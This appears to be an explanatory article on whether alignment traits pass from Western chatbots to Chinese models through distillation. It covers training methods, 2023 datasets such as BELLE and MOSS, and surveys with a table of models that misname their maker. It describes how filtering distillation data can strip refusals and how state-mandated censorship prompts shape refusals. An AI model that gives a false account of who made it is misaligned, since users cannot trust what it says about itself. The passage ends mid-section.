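# Distillation from Western model outputs as a channel of alignment transfer to Chinese models

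## Distillation, alignment and what could cross over

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models. For example, Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, which Toner (2026) cited as an ordinary, legitimate use of distillation in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

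Distillation causes disputes when the teacher and student models belong to competitors. Chinese developers have trained chatbots on text generated by ChatGPT, Claude and other Western models, at first using public datasets. US companies now accuse some of these developers of collecting such text in bulk through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed accusation. China's commerce ministry replies that the accusations lack any real evidence, in a statement translated by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown University.

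Most of that quarrel is about capability, meaning how much skill at coding or reasoning the Chinese firms got cheaply. Alignment is a separate matter. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) adopts a definition of it as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". A Western chatbot has a manner of speaking, declines some requests, leans one way or another on politics and gives its own name when asked. A model trained on its answers may pick up some of these traits along with the skill, whether or not its developer wants them.

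### From base model to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how assistants are made, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly wrote "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", but then ran on into fragments about an online gambling law and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. It had learned the fact but not the habit of answering a question and then stopping.

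The model learns this habit in later training, called post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For the 2006 prompt, an example might pair the question with one plain sentence naming Bush. After training on thousands of such pairs on many subjects, the model answers prompts outside the set in the same way.

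The next stage of training uses preference data. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, one with just the name and one that adds the dates of Bush's terms, and a human labeler marks the second as better. From many such judgments the developer can train a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting how much labelers would like them. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has been through this kind of post-training, replies to Lambert's prompt with "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and then gives the dates of his two terms.

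OpenAI set the pattern for training models with human feedback with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning stage and 33,000 for the rankings. Labelers preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. Whatever alignment a student model takes from a Western teacher therefore comes indirectly from the preferences of some such group and of the company that instructed it.

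### Copying probabilities and copying text

Distillation in its original form required the probabilities a teacher model gives to all possible answers, not just its top answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) worked mainly with networks that sort images or sounds into classes. Such a network gives a probability to every class, and even the probabilities of the wrong classes are informative. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student that learns to match all these probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalizes that it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

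Many of these probabilities are tiny, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the list before copying it. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for class i, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T brings the small values up to where they can influence training. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one 146. The small network made only 74 when it also had to match the large one's flattened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the material they used for the transfer. After they corrected one bias setting, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having picked up the shape of a 3 from the faint chances of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

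The same method works for language models, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This requires access to those probabilities, and often requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, as Lambert notes. A customer of a rival's chatbot usually has neither the probabilities nor a model with a matching tokenizer.

The form that matters across company lines goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who were trying to shrink translation systems. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. Nobody can add up a sum over every possible sentence, so they put a single sentence in place of the full distribution, the most probable one that a search of the teacher's outputs turned up. What is left is ordinary training on text. For a set of prompts xᵢ and the answers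 yᵢ that the teacher wrote, the student minimizes

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the student's weights, and p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. An answer with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. Training reduces this total, which pushes the student towards whatever the teacher wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning with answers written by the teacher model instead of by people.

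The formula uses only the student's probabilities and the teacher's text, so the trainer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. Researchers call this black-box distillation. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it as the practical reality for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude, whose makers sell answers through an API (a connection for other companies' software) and keep the models' internals private. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the students trained on 4,000 of the teacher's answers, without access to its weights, probabilities or training data.

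A single text answer carries much less information than the teacher's full probability distribution. Kim and Rush estimated that the teacher's top sentence carried on average 1.3% of its total probability in German–English translation. But they also pointed out that if the trainer draws answers at random from the teacher, the average text loss equals the loss over the full distribution, so with enough samples the student would learn the same thing from text. In practice, the limit is coverage, which depends on the prompts the trainer chooses. A million coding tasks would reveal very little about how the teacher responds when asked for a poison recipe. Providers also often hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, so even a paying customer may see only part of what the teacher produced.

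Chatbot answers can also enter a training set without anyone having queried the chatbot for that purpose, which is called contamination. People post the answers on websites, and developers collect them when they scrape the web for training data. The effect on the student model can resemble that of deliberate distillation, which makes the two hard to tell apart afterwards.

Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot "steal" a model wholesale, because it works only as one part of a larger training process.

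### The teacher as grader

Chen and colleagues point out that a student model trained to copy answers sees good answers but never learns which of its own habits to drop. A teacher model can help by comparing answers to the same prompt, from the student or from several models, and picking the better one. These judgments become preference data. The method is attractive on price alone, since Lambert puts a single human preference judgment at a dollar or more and one from a strong model at under a cent.

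OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is a well-documented case. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), part of its preference data came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which chose preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs were made without a judge, using a large Qwen model to write the preferred answer and a very small Qwen model to write the rejected one. Alibaba makes Qwen, so this was an American institute training on the outputs of Chinese models. Transfer from American to Chinese models is harder to document, though Anthropic says that DeepSeek gave Claude grading tasks with written checklists, in effect using it as a reward model.

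Mixed forms also exist. Chen and colleagues pair each teacher answer with the student's own attempt from before training, and mark the teacher's as preferred and the student's as rejected. The method in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) draws fresh answers from the student as it improves and judges them using guidance extracted from the teacher's text. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student when its answers pass for the teacher's. Their student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored comparably to GPT-5-Chat on a general chat test. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and a score for overall answer quality is little evidence of how a model handles refusals or politics.

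A model that grades a student's answers passes on its preferences, though not necessarily its wording. Lambert describes model-written preference data as low in noise and high in bias, and notes that models tend to favour their own answers when they judge. A student graded by Claude could therefore drift towards Claude's manner without training on any text Claude wrote. Searching the training data for Claude's stock phrases would not detect this influence.

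### Five meanings of "alignment transfer"

The claim that alignment crossed from a Western model to a Chinese one can mean any of five things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The most visible trait that could cross over is conversational manner, including warmth, response length, hedging, and frequent use of headings and bullet points. By Lambert's account, a few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a model's manner substantially, so it takes little training to make a Chinese chatbot sound like ChatGPT.

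A safety refusal is a response in which a model declines a request because helping could lead to harm. Lambert shows that a model can keep refusing while its manner changes. Asked "Where can I buy steroids?", versions of one small Llama model trained to have different personalities all declined, one sarcastically, one gently and one with a short speech about rivers carving stone. A student model could presumably learn either the refusal or the tone without the other. Anthropic asserts, without reporting a test in its post, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Some safeguards could hardly transfer through distillation in any case, because they are filters outside the model that block an answer before the user sees it.

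Political positions include both what a model asserts on contested questions and what it declines to discuss. For Chinese models, this includes political censorship, which means refusing, evading or giving the official line on topics that the state restricts. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots about the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, and none gave any information. One replied, "Hello, I'm not able to answer this question for the time being". Out of context, that could pass for a safety refusal, and a simple count of refusals would not separate the two. Training may not separate them either. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist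 Party.

Stated identity is the name and maker that a model gives when asked. A misidentification, which is a model's claim to be another company's model, suggests that another model's text entered the training data, perhaps only by contamination. But developers can remove names, and Lambert mentions that they commonly strip phrases such as "as an AI model built by..." from training text. So a correct name proves nothing about the other four.

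The last item is the method a developer uses to produce these traits: the written guidelines, the instructions to labelers, the reward model and the order of the training stages. Toner lists training recipes among a company's trade secrets, separate from its data and its weights. Manner, refusals, political positions and a name can all show in the text a model writes, so a student can copy them and an outsider can test for them, but the text does not show the method. A refusal reads the same whether a contractor wrote the example behind it or a model revised its own draft against a list of principles. In *Alignment Details*, a user called puffy310, who already had the model's answers, praised the alignment of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and asked how the company had collected the data. The reply pointed to a technical report and said that Alibaba could disclose no more.

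A developer can also adapt the method to new goals. Ball and Hackemann observe that when training relies on written guidelines, a company can change those guidelines with relatively little technical effort. Copied answers, by contrast, reflect choices the teacher model's developer has already made.

### The dispute over publishing alignment research

These distinctions bear on whether alignment researchers should worry about who reads their papers. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because the technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, depending on who chooses the values. They argue that published work on better alignment therefore also helps authoritarian governments make models conform. They still want the research to continue, since they think unaligned systems would do serious harm, but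 they call for audits, competition between models and more candour from researchers about misuse. Reboot's *ai alignment is censorship* argues more bluntly that the mechanisms are largely the same whatever they are called. Others reply that this objection focuses on the wrong channel. They say Chinese developers got aligned behaviour by training on the outputs of Western models, and that rules about what researchers may publish don't cover a chatbot's answers to its customers.

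## Training data written by ChatGPT in early Chinese chatbots

In 2023 several Chinese teams trained chatbots on text that OpenAI's models had written. They named the teacher model in their papers and on dataset cards (the descriptions that accompany data posted online), and many also posted the data. These admissions are the firmest evidence that the channel existed, because they come from the developers themselves. Many of the projects built on two collections from the United States, conversations from the website ShareGPT and Stanford University's Alpaca dataset.

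### Alpaca and ShareGPT

Alpaca's method, Self-Instruct, uses a language model to write training examples. *Self-Instruct* (2022) began with 175 seed tasks written by people. A program shows the model a few tasks and prompts it to write new ones, which the model then answers. The new tasks are added to the pool for the next round. The first version used GPT-3's "davinci" model. It produced 52,000 instructions with more than 82,000 worked examples, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023).

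Davinci was a base model, so it had little alignment to pass on. In March 2023, the Stanford research center CRFM (2023) ran the procedure with text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model that had already been through post-training. Most of Stanford's other changes, listed alongside its code, saved money, such as asking the model for 20 instructions at once. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on them took three hours and less than $100 of computing.

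The student model, also called Alpaca, came close to its teacher on everyday requests. Five authors compared the two blind on tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, preferring Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca also picked up some of its teacher's style. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Stanford CRFM attributed to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. The team wrote that it had "not designed adequate safety measures", and its public demo relied on a separate OpenAI filter to catch harmful content. It also barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibit using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models.

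ShareGPT's text came from real ChatGPT conversations that users had posted. For LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), researchers at Berkeley and other universities collected about 70,000 of them, without having to pay OpenAI for the text. They dropped some inappropriate or low-quality samples, cut long chats into segments and trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights for about $300. Unlike Alpaca's prompts, which all descend from 175 seed tasks, ShareGPT's were whatever users chose to ask, so a refusal could enter the data whenever someone provoked one and posted it. LMSYS kept its dataset private, but Chinese teams were soon training on ShareGPT conversations too.

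### Chinese versions of Alpaca

Beike, a Chinese property company, made one of the largest Chinese training sets for its model BELLE. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) translated Alpaca's seed tasks into Chinese and rewrote some that relied heavily on Western culture. They then had ChatGPT generate more examples from these seeds and trained an open multilingual model on 200,000 to 2 million of those examples. The cultural editing applied only to the seeds, and ChatGPT wrote the answers, so the model learned OpenAI's way of responding to Chinese questions.

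A month later, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) at the same company described in *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* how they cleaned the data, cutting 2.3 million raw samples to 500,000. They removed duplicates, then selected for quality with measures such as perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. These steps target repetition and muddled logic, and wouldn't specifically remove refusals or mentions of OpenAI.

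The cleaned data seemed to help a lot. On a Chinese test, excluding math and code, a LLaMA model scored 0.670 without BELLE's data and 0.762 with it, while ChatGPT scored 0.824. But Ji and colleagues warned that part of the gain might have come from the test's resemblance to the training data. ChatGPT had generated both, and it also graded the answers.

In their comparison of languages, a model trained on English Alpaca-style data scored 0.659 on the Chinese test, and one trained on the Chinese versions scored 0.679. Most of what the model learned about answering in English therefore carried over to Chinese. If refusals carry over equally well, English data alone could shape how a Chinese chatbot declines requests, but the test measured only answer quality.

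There is direct evidence that BELLE did not fully pick up ChatGPT's safety behaviour. On the project's code page, *BELLE*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the model could not reliably recognize harmful instructions and could produce harmful statements as a result. The likely reason is that BELLE had few refusals to copy. ChatGPT would have declined many harmful requests, but a dataset built from ordinary tasks rarely contains them.

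Despite these disclosures, it is not entirely clear which model wrote the BELLE data. Beike's papers credit ChatGPT, while *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) attributes about 1.5 million BELLE examples to text-davinci-003. They may be describing different releases. The choice of model matters at least for style, because text-davinci-003's answers were much shorter than ChatGPT's.

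Other developers then reused the data without querying OpenAI's models. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) combined about 500,000 BELLE pairs with Guanaco, a multilingual extension of Alpaca's tasks. Guanaco contains 534,530 samples, which cost $6,000 to generate. Anyone who trains on such a dataset distills from ChatGPT without needing an OpenAI account, and OpenAI would have no record of it.

In April 2023, Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research, part of an American company, released 52,000 English and 52,000 Chinese examples with answers from GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT (*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, 2023). ChatGPT translated Alpaca's instructions into Chinese, and GPT-4 wrote new answers in Chinese rather than translating existing ones.

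Training on GPT-4's answers instead of text-davinci-003's improved helpfulness much more than safety. Peng and colleagues asked human raters to compare a LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's English answers with Alpaca, which was trained on text-davinci-003's. The GPT-4-trained model won 54% of the votes on helpfulness and Alpaca won 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead. Both models were trained on answers to the same 52,000 instructions, so GPT-4 had no more opportunities to refuse than text-davinci-003 did.

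Developers could also add Chinese values from other sources. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* describes the instruction collection COIG as including about 3,000 samples presenting "shared human values in the Chinese-speaking world", and further samples on regional values. A model trained on both COIG and BELLE could have ChatGPT's manner but a different set of stated values.

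### One record, from seed to student

The student model learns to copy Alpaca records written by text-davinci-003. After seeing a few seed tasks, text-davinci-003 writes an instruction, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", and then the answer. The record stores them in separate fields, which *GPT 4 LLM*, the code page for the GPT-4 data, lists as "instruction", "input" (optional context) and "output".

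The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project used such records both in English and in Chinese translation. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) first added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text. For fine-tuning, they put each instruction into a fixed template that begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task" and added the output after it. Only the output counts toward the loss, so the student is trained to produce only the teacher's part of the record, in this case three health tips in text-davinci-003's words or a Chinese translation of them.

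Their data included about 50,000 original Alpaca records and 50,000 translated ones. They generated more with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, by prompting it with a subject area and a type of instruction instead of seed tasks. The full mix had at least 2 million examples, including 550,000 for translation and 250,000 from an existing Chinese benchmark collection. Subtracting the other sources from the smallest mix leaves roughly 1.1 million examples from gpt-3.5-turbo.

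Training works the same way when the output in a record is a refusal. It raises the probability of "I'm sorry" after a dangerous request, just as it raises the probability of "eat a balanced diet" after a question about health. Whether the student learns to refuse depends on whether anyone sent the teacher dangerous requests and kept its replies.

### Fudan's MOSS and its written-in refusals

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released MOSS, a chatbot with 16 billion weights, in February 2023, three weeks before Alpaca. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *MOSS* describes how the team wrote 188 seed prompts in English and Chinese about being helpful and honest. Text-davinci-003 expanded these into more than a million prompts and then wrote the conversations that followed. This produced 570,000 English and 590,000 Chinese conversations, according to OpenMOSS's model card, *moss-moon-003-sft*.

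For MOSS's harmlessness data, Fudan's team needed hostile prompts, such as a question about how to rob a bank. Text-davinci-003 was hard to use for this because OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. The team instead used 38,873 English prompts that Anthropic had published from its red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. MOSS's first safety data therefore combined OpenAI's outputs with a dataset from published American safety research. This complicates the argument that access to a teacher's answers makes publication irrelevant, because the team could buy the answers but still relied on Anthropic's published prompts.

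The team also gave text-davinci-003 a character to play, a polite and harmless assistant named MOSS, made by a Fudan laboratory and with China as its nationality. The description said that MOSS "refuses with detailed explanations" when someone asks for something impossible or unethical. Fudan thus chose the name and the general policy, while OpenAI's model determined which requests were unethical and how to phrase each refusal. A model trained on this text could learn ChatGPT-like refusals and still give its own name correctly. This is one reason that cases of models calling themselves ChatGPT show only part of the transfer.

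After publicly releasing the first version of MOSS, the team collected about 100,000 user prompts and picked roughly 10,000 as new seeds. They then used gpt-3.5-turbo to generate a second dataset of about 1.1 million conversations. The card for *moss-003-sft-data* lists 74,573 of them as "Harmless", about 7% of the total. The team removed the honesty conversations from the public release because they contained private information. In the MOSS project, "honesty" mainly referred to information about the assistant itself, including its name and developer, so the public release lacks the conversations that would show how MOSS learned its identity.

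On a test of how often models continue a sentence offensively, MOSS had a lower toxicity score than Alpaca, LLaMA, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Sun and colleagues credit their harmlessness examples. That may be right, but they report no toxicity score for MOSS before fine-tuning, and the other models differed from MOSS in base model and training text. The test also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as explaining how to commit a robbery.

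### What filtering takes out

When Tsinghua University researchers built the UltraChat dataset from ChatGPT's output, they deliberately removed some of ChatGPT's manner. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how they had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and one the assistant. ChatGPT also supplied the list of topics and most of the opening questions. This produced 1,468,352 dialogues, which averaged about 1,470 tokens each, compared with 91 for an Alpaca example. To make the simulated users more realistic, the team cut excessively polite phrases such as "Thank you", along with the assistant's "You're welcome". Although the developers were Chinese, the dialogues were in English.

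Removing a "You're welcome" from the training data is trivial, but the same kind of edit can change a student model's safety behaviour. In 2023, ChatGPT often opened its refusals with "As an AI language model". A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to sound like ChatGPT would naturally search the data for that phrase, and can handle the examples that contain it in two ways.

Suppose a dataset has 100 questions about building a weapon, and ChatGPT answered each one "As an AI language model, I cannot help with that." If the developer deletes only "As an AI language model," the student model still trains on 100 refusals, but they lose one sign that ChatGPT wrote them. If the developer deletes every record containing the phrase, the student trains on none of these refusals. Its response to such questions then depends on its base model and the rest of the data, and it may well answer them if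 it has learned to answer everything else helpfully.

The phrase also introduced ChatGPT's disclaimers on matters of opinion, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal beliefs". Deleting whole records would therefore also remove examples of neutrality on political questions. Deletions meant to hide ChatGPT's role could weaken two kinds of alignment the developer wanted to keep, while leaving the lists, headings and measured tone of the remaining answers unchanged.

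### GPT-4's judgments in UltraFeedback

The teacher model also supplied scores for UltraFeedback, a dataset from researchers at Tsinghua and several companies, including Tencent. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat. For each instruction, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and many open models. They collected 255,864 answers in total.

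GPT-4 then read all four answers to an instruction together and scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each score. In a separate pass, it took the role of a tutor and wrote a critique of each answer, suggesting improvements. The team used the scores, mixed with some human preference data, to train a reward model, UltraRM, which then guided the training of a LLaMA-based chatbot.

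Cui and colleagues write that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". The annotator in UltraFeedback is GPT-4, whose preferences were a fair stand-in for human ones on ordinary questions. Averaged over four human-labeled datasets, a version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's scores matched human preferences 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding human data to the training raised the figure to 71%.

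GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers on four qualities, and harmlessness was not one of them. An answer that followed a dangerous instruction fully and accurately could score well on all four, while a refusal could lose points for not following instructions. GPT-4 may have marked harmful answers down anyway, since its own training presumably affected its scoring, but the scoring instructions didn't require this. UltraFeedback therefore mostly transfers GPT-4's preferences about what makes an answer helpful.

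Fudan also used GPT-4 as a judge. Sun and colleagues gave it six answers to each of 113,000 prompts, five from OpenAI models and one from MOSS, and had it choose the better answer in each of the 15 possible pairs. They trained a preference model on these choices and used it to label conversations with quality scores from 0 to 100. MOSS was trained on the labeled conversations, and the developers always ask it for an answer of quality 100 when MOSS is used. The team stressed that they used no human annotation in this process, so GPT-4 was the only source of MOSS's preference data.

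### ByteDance's use of OpenAI's models

Most of the projects described so far came from universities and small teams that published their methods, but the use of OpenAI's models by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, became public through the press. In December 2023 The Verge reported, based on internal documents, that ByteDance had relied on these models throughout the development of its own language model, under the code name Project Seed. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project and had removed it from its training data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended the company's account while it investigated.

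A different account appeared in August 2026, when Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relayed a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had forbidden researchers to distill rival models under a policy dating from 2023. By this account, the company accepted slower progress as a result, and several smaller Chinese rivals overtook it.

The accounts are compatible if the ban came in mid-2023, when ByteDance says it removed the GPT data, but not if the ban means that ByteDance never trained on a rival's text, because the company had already admitted some early use. They also differ on the extent of that use, with The Verge describing reliance through nearly every phase and ByteDance describing only annotation at the start. Even the more limited use could matter for alignment, since annotation may mean that GPT scored or labeled answers,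 as it did for UltraFeedback.

Stan also points out that ByteDance is the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused of distillation. That is some evidence that ByteDance kept to the ban in later years. It has little bearing on 2023, because Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, and the earlier dispute was about OpenAI.

### The end of disclosure

Larger developers were already less forthcoming about their training data in 2023. Sun and colleagues compared open models from the eight months after ChatGPT's release and listed the fine-tuning data as "Unknown" for both InternLM, from Shanghai, and ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot released in March 2023.

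The comparison lists human annotation and human feedback for Alibaba's Qwen, but this doesn't rule out that Qwen was also trained on model-written text.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their training data private, so an undisclosed dataset is not evidence of distillation. But without disclosure, readers can't infer from the documented cases how the other models were trained. BELLE, MOSS and the Chinese versions of Alpaca were small models, with 7 to 33 billion weights, and their papers don't show what DeepSeek or Moonshot later used to train much larger ones.

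Later reports that name a teacher model may name a Chinese one. By early 2025, dataset builders in China were generating conversations with DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5, where two years earlier they would have used ChatGPT. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (December 2024) states that V2.5 wrote training answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and that human annotators checked them. If V2.5 had learned some of its manner or refusals from ChatGPT's text, V3 could have inherited them through V2.5, and the report would still be accurate in naming DeepSeek's own model as the teacher.

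## Chinese models that say they are ChatGPT or Claude

After developers stopped naming their teacher models, outsiders began asking the developers' chatbots who they were. A chatbot cannot look up who made it, so it answers "Who are you?" like any other question, with text that its training made likely. Developers can include its name in training examples or in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If they do neither, the name has to come from the rest of the training data, and several Chinese chatbots have answered "ChatGPT" or "Claude".

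### Spark, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5

The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek launched its chatbot Spark on May 6, 2023. According to TechNode's *iflytek unveils large language model claims it outperforms chatgpt* (2023), iFlytek's chairman said Spark already beat ChatGPT at generating text and at math. Four days later charlieethan (2023), a user of the Chinese developer forum V2EX, posted an English exchange in which Spark named Microsoft as its developer and linked to Microsoft's documentation. When other users tried to reproduce this, Spark gave its correct name. It directed one of them to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but only after that user asked whether an Azure account was necessary.

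*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exchange in which Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent the user to an OpenAI page for technical details. Some people suspected that Spark was relabelled ChatGPT. iFlytek denied this and said that Spark had trained on widely used datasets that happened to contain OpenAI links. In answering the accusation, iFlytek also conceded that the training data included material about OpenAI.

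DeepSeek-V3 drew the same suspicion in December 2024. Neowin reported that on December 27 the researcher Lucas Beyer had the model answer eight times, and it claimed to be ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek-V3 three times. Beyer thought this gave "a rough idea of some of their training data distribution". With only eight answers, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the ChatGPT share runs from about 24% to 91%. Some press coverage went much further than Beyer, such as TechRadar's article *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT, and I think that's all the proof I need*.

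Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (Nuñez, 2026) reports the explanation Moonshot's staff gave in a question session on Reddit. They said the model would very probably answer "Kimi" with the right system prompt, but an empty system prompt put it in an "undefined area", where its answer reflected its pretraining data. According to the staff, Moonshot had given extra weight to recent coding text from the web, where the name "Claude" seemed to be common.

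The staff added that K2.5 outperformed Claude on many benchmarks. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a student model gets most of its training elsewhere and can beat its teacher on some tests. According to the changelog on the model card, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot removed the default system prompt on January 29. After that, anyone who ran the downloaded model without writing a system prompt was running it with none, which is when it tends to say "Claude".

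### How often models give the wrong name

Li and colleagues put 77 questions about identity to 27 models, 17 of them Chinese. They collected questions from the internet and had a language model write variations, including Chinese questions for American models and English ones for Chinese models. Another language model classified the answers, and they stopped questioning each model after its first error. Seven models (25.93%) made an error. Spark was not among them, and answered every identity question with the same stock introduction naming iFlytek. The company had evidently fixed the problem, so Spark's answers don't show what it had trained on.

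Li and colleagues included several kinds of error in the 25.93%, such as vague or incorrect descriptions of the model's purpose, so it is not the share of models that call themselves ChatGPT. Naming the wrong creator accounted for 63% of the errors they saw, and models almost never claimed outright to be another model.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, tested 102 models with 32 prompts, including questions such as "What is your name?", Chinese translations of those questions, and plain greetings. With repeats, each model received 56 queries, none with a system prompt. The survey excluded 25 other models because every company hosting them inserted hidden instructions. A program searched the answers and reasoning traces only for the names of other models and their makers.

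The survey's introduction reports that 36 models identified themselves as another model at least once, while its results section gives 38. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, Step 3.5 Flash at 27%, Mercury 2 at 23% and DeepSeek V3 at 16%. One of DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's reasoning traces contained "As ChatGPT, I should respond with a polite, informative answer", and Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude even in reply to "hi". Qwen3 Coder Flash called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several other Qwen models misidentified themselves only when the prompt was in Chinese, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two models from the French company Mistral.

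Some of these claims were easy to correct. Qwen3.5 Plus stopped claiming to come from Google as soon as it was told its real name. Kimi K2.5 replied in one run that it would be skeptical, and in another that it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights.

The share of models that give a wrong name at least once depends heavily on how many times each model is asked. A model that gives a wrong name in 1% of its answers has a 43% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁶) of doing so at least once in 56 queries, and a 96% chance in 320. A follow-up survey, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The increase from about a third of models to 60% therefore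 doesn't show that the problem grew.

The share of answers is a better measure, and in the follow-up about 8% of answers gave a wrong name. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, published by a company that sells access to models, has almost the same figure for a newer set. Of 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages, 8.2% named another company. The average hides very large differences between models and languages:

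| Model (developer) | Correct in English | Correct in Simplified Chinese | Correct in French | Most common wrong company, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 3.0% | 47.0% | 4.0% | OpenAI, 77.1% |
| LongCat 2.5 preview (Meituan) | 6.0% | 55.0% | 6.0% | Anthropic, 41.2% |
| Hy3 preview (Tencent) | 59.1% | 98.2% | 0.9% | Anthropic, 29.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code (ByteDance) | 57.3% | 97.3% | 10.0% | OpenAI, 28.7% |
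| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 80.0% | 94.5% | 29.1% | Google, 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 100% | 100% | 100% | None recorded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 100% | 67.3% | 100% | DeepSeek, 2.6% |

### Three explanations

The usual suspicion is that the developer distilled the model directly from ChatGPT or Claude answers and failed to filter out some that contained the teacher's name. Even if the developer removed every mention of the name, the student might infer it from the teacher's style.

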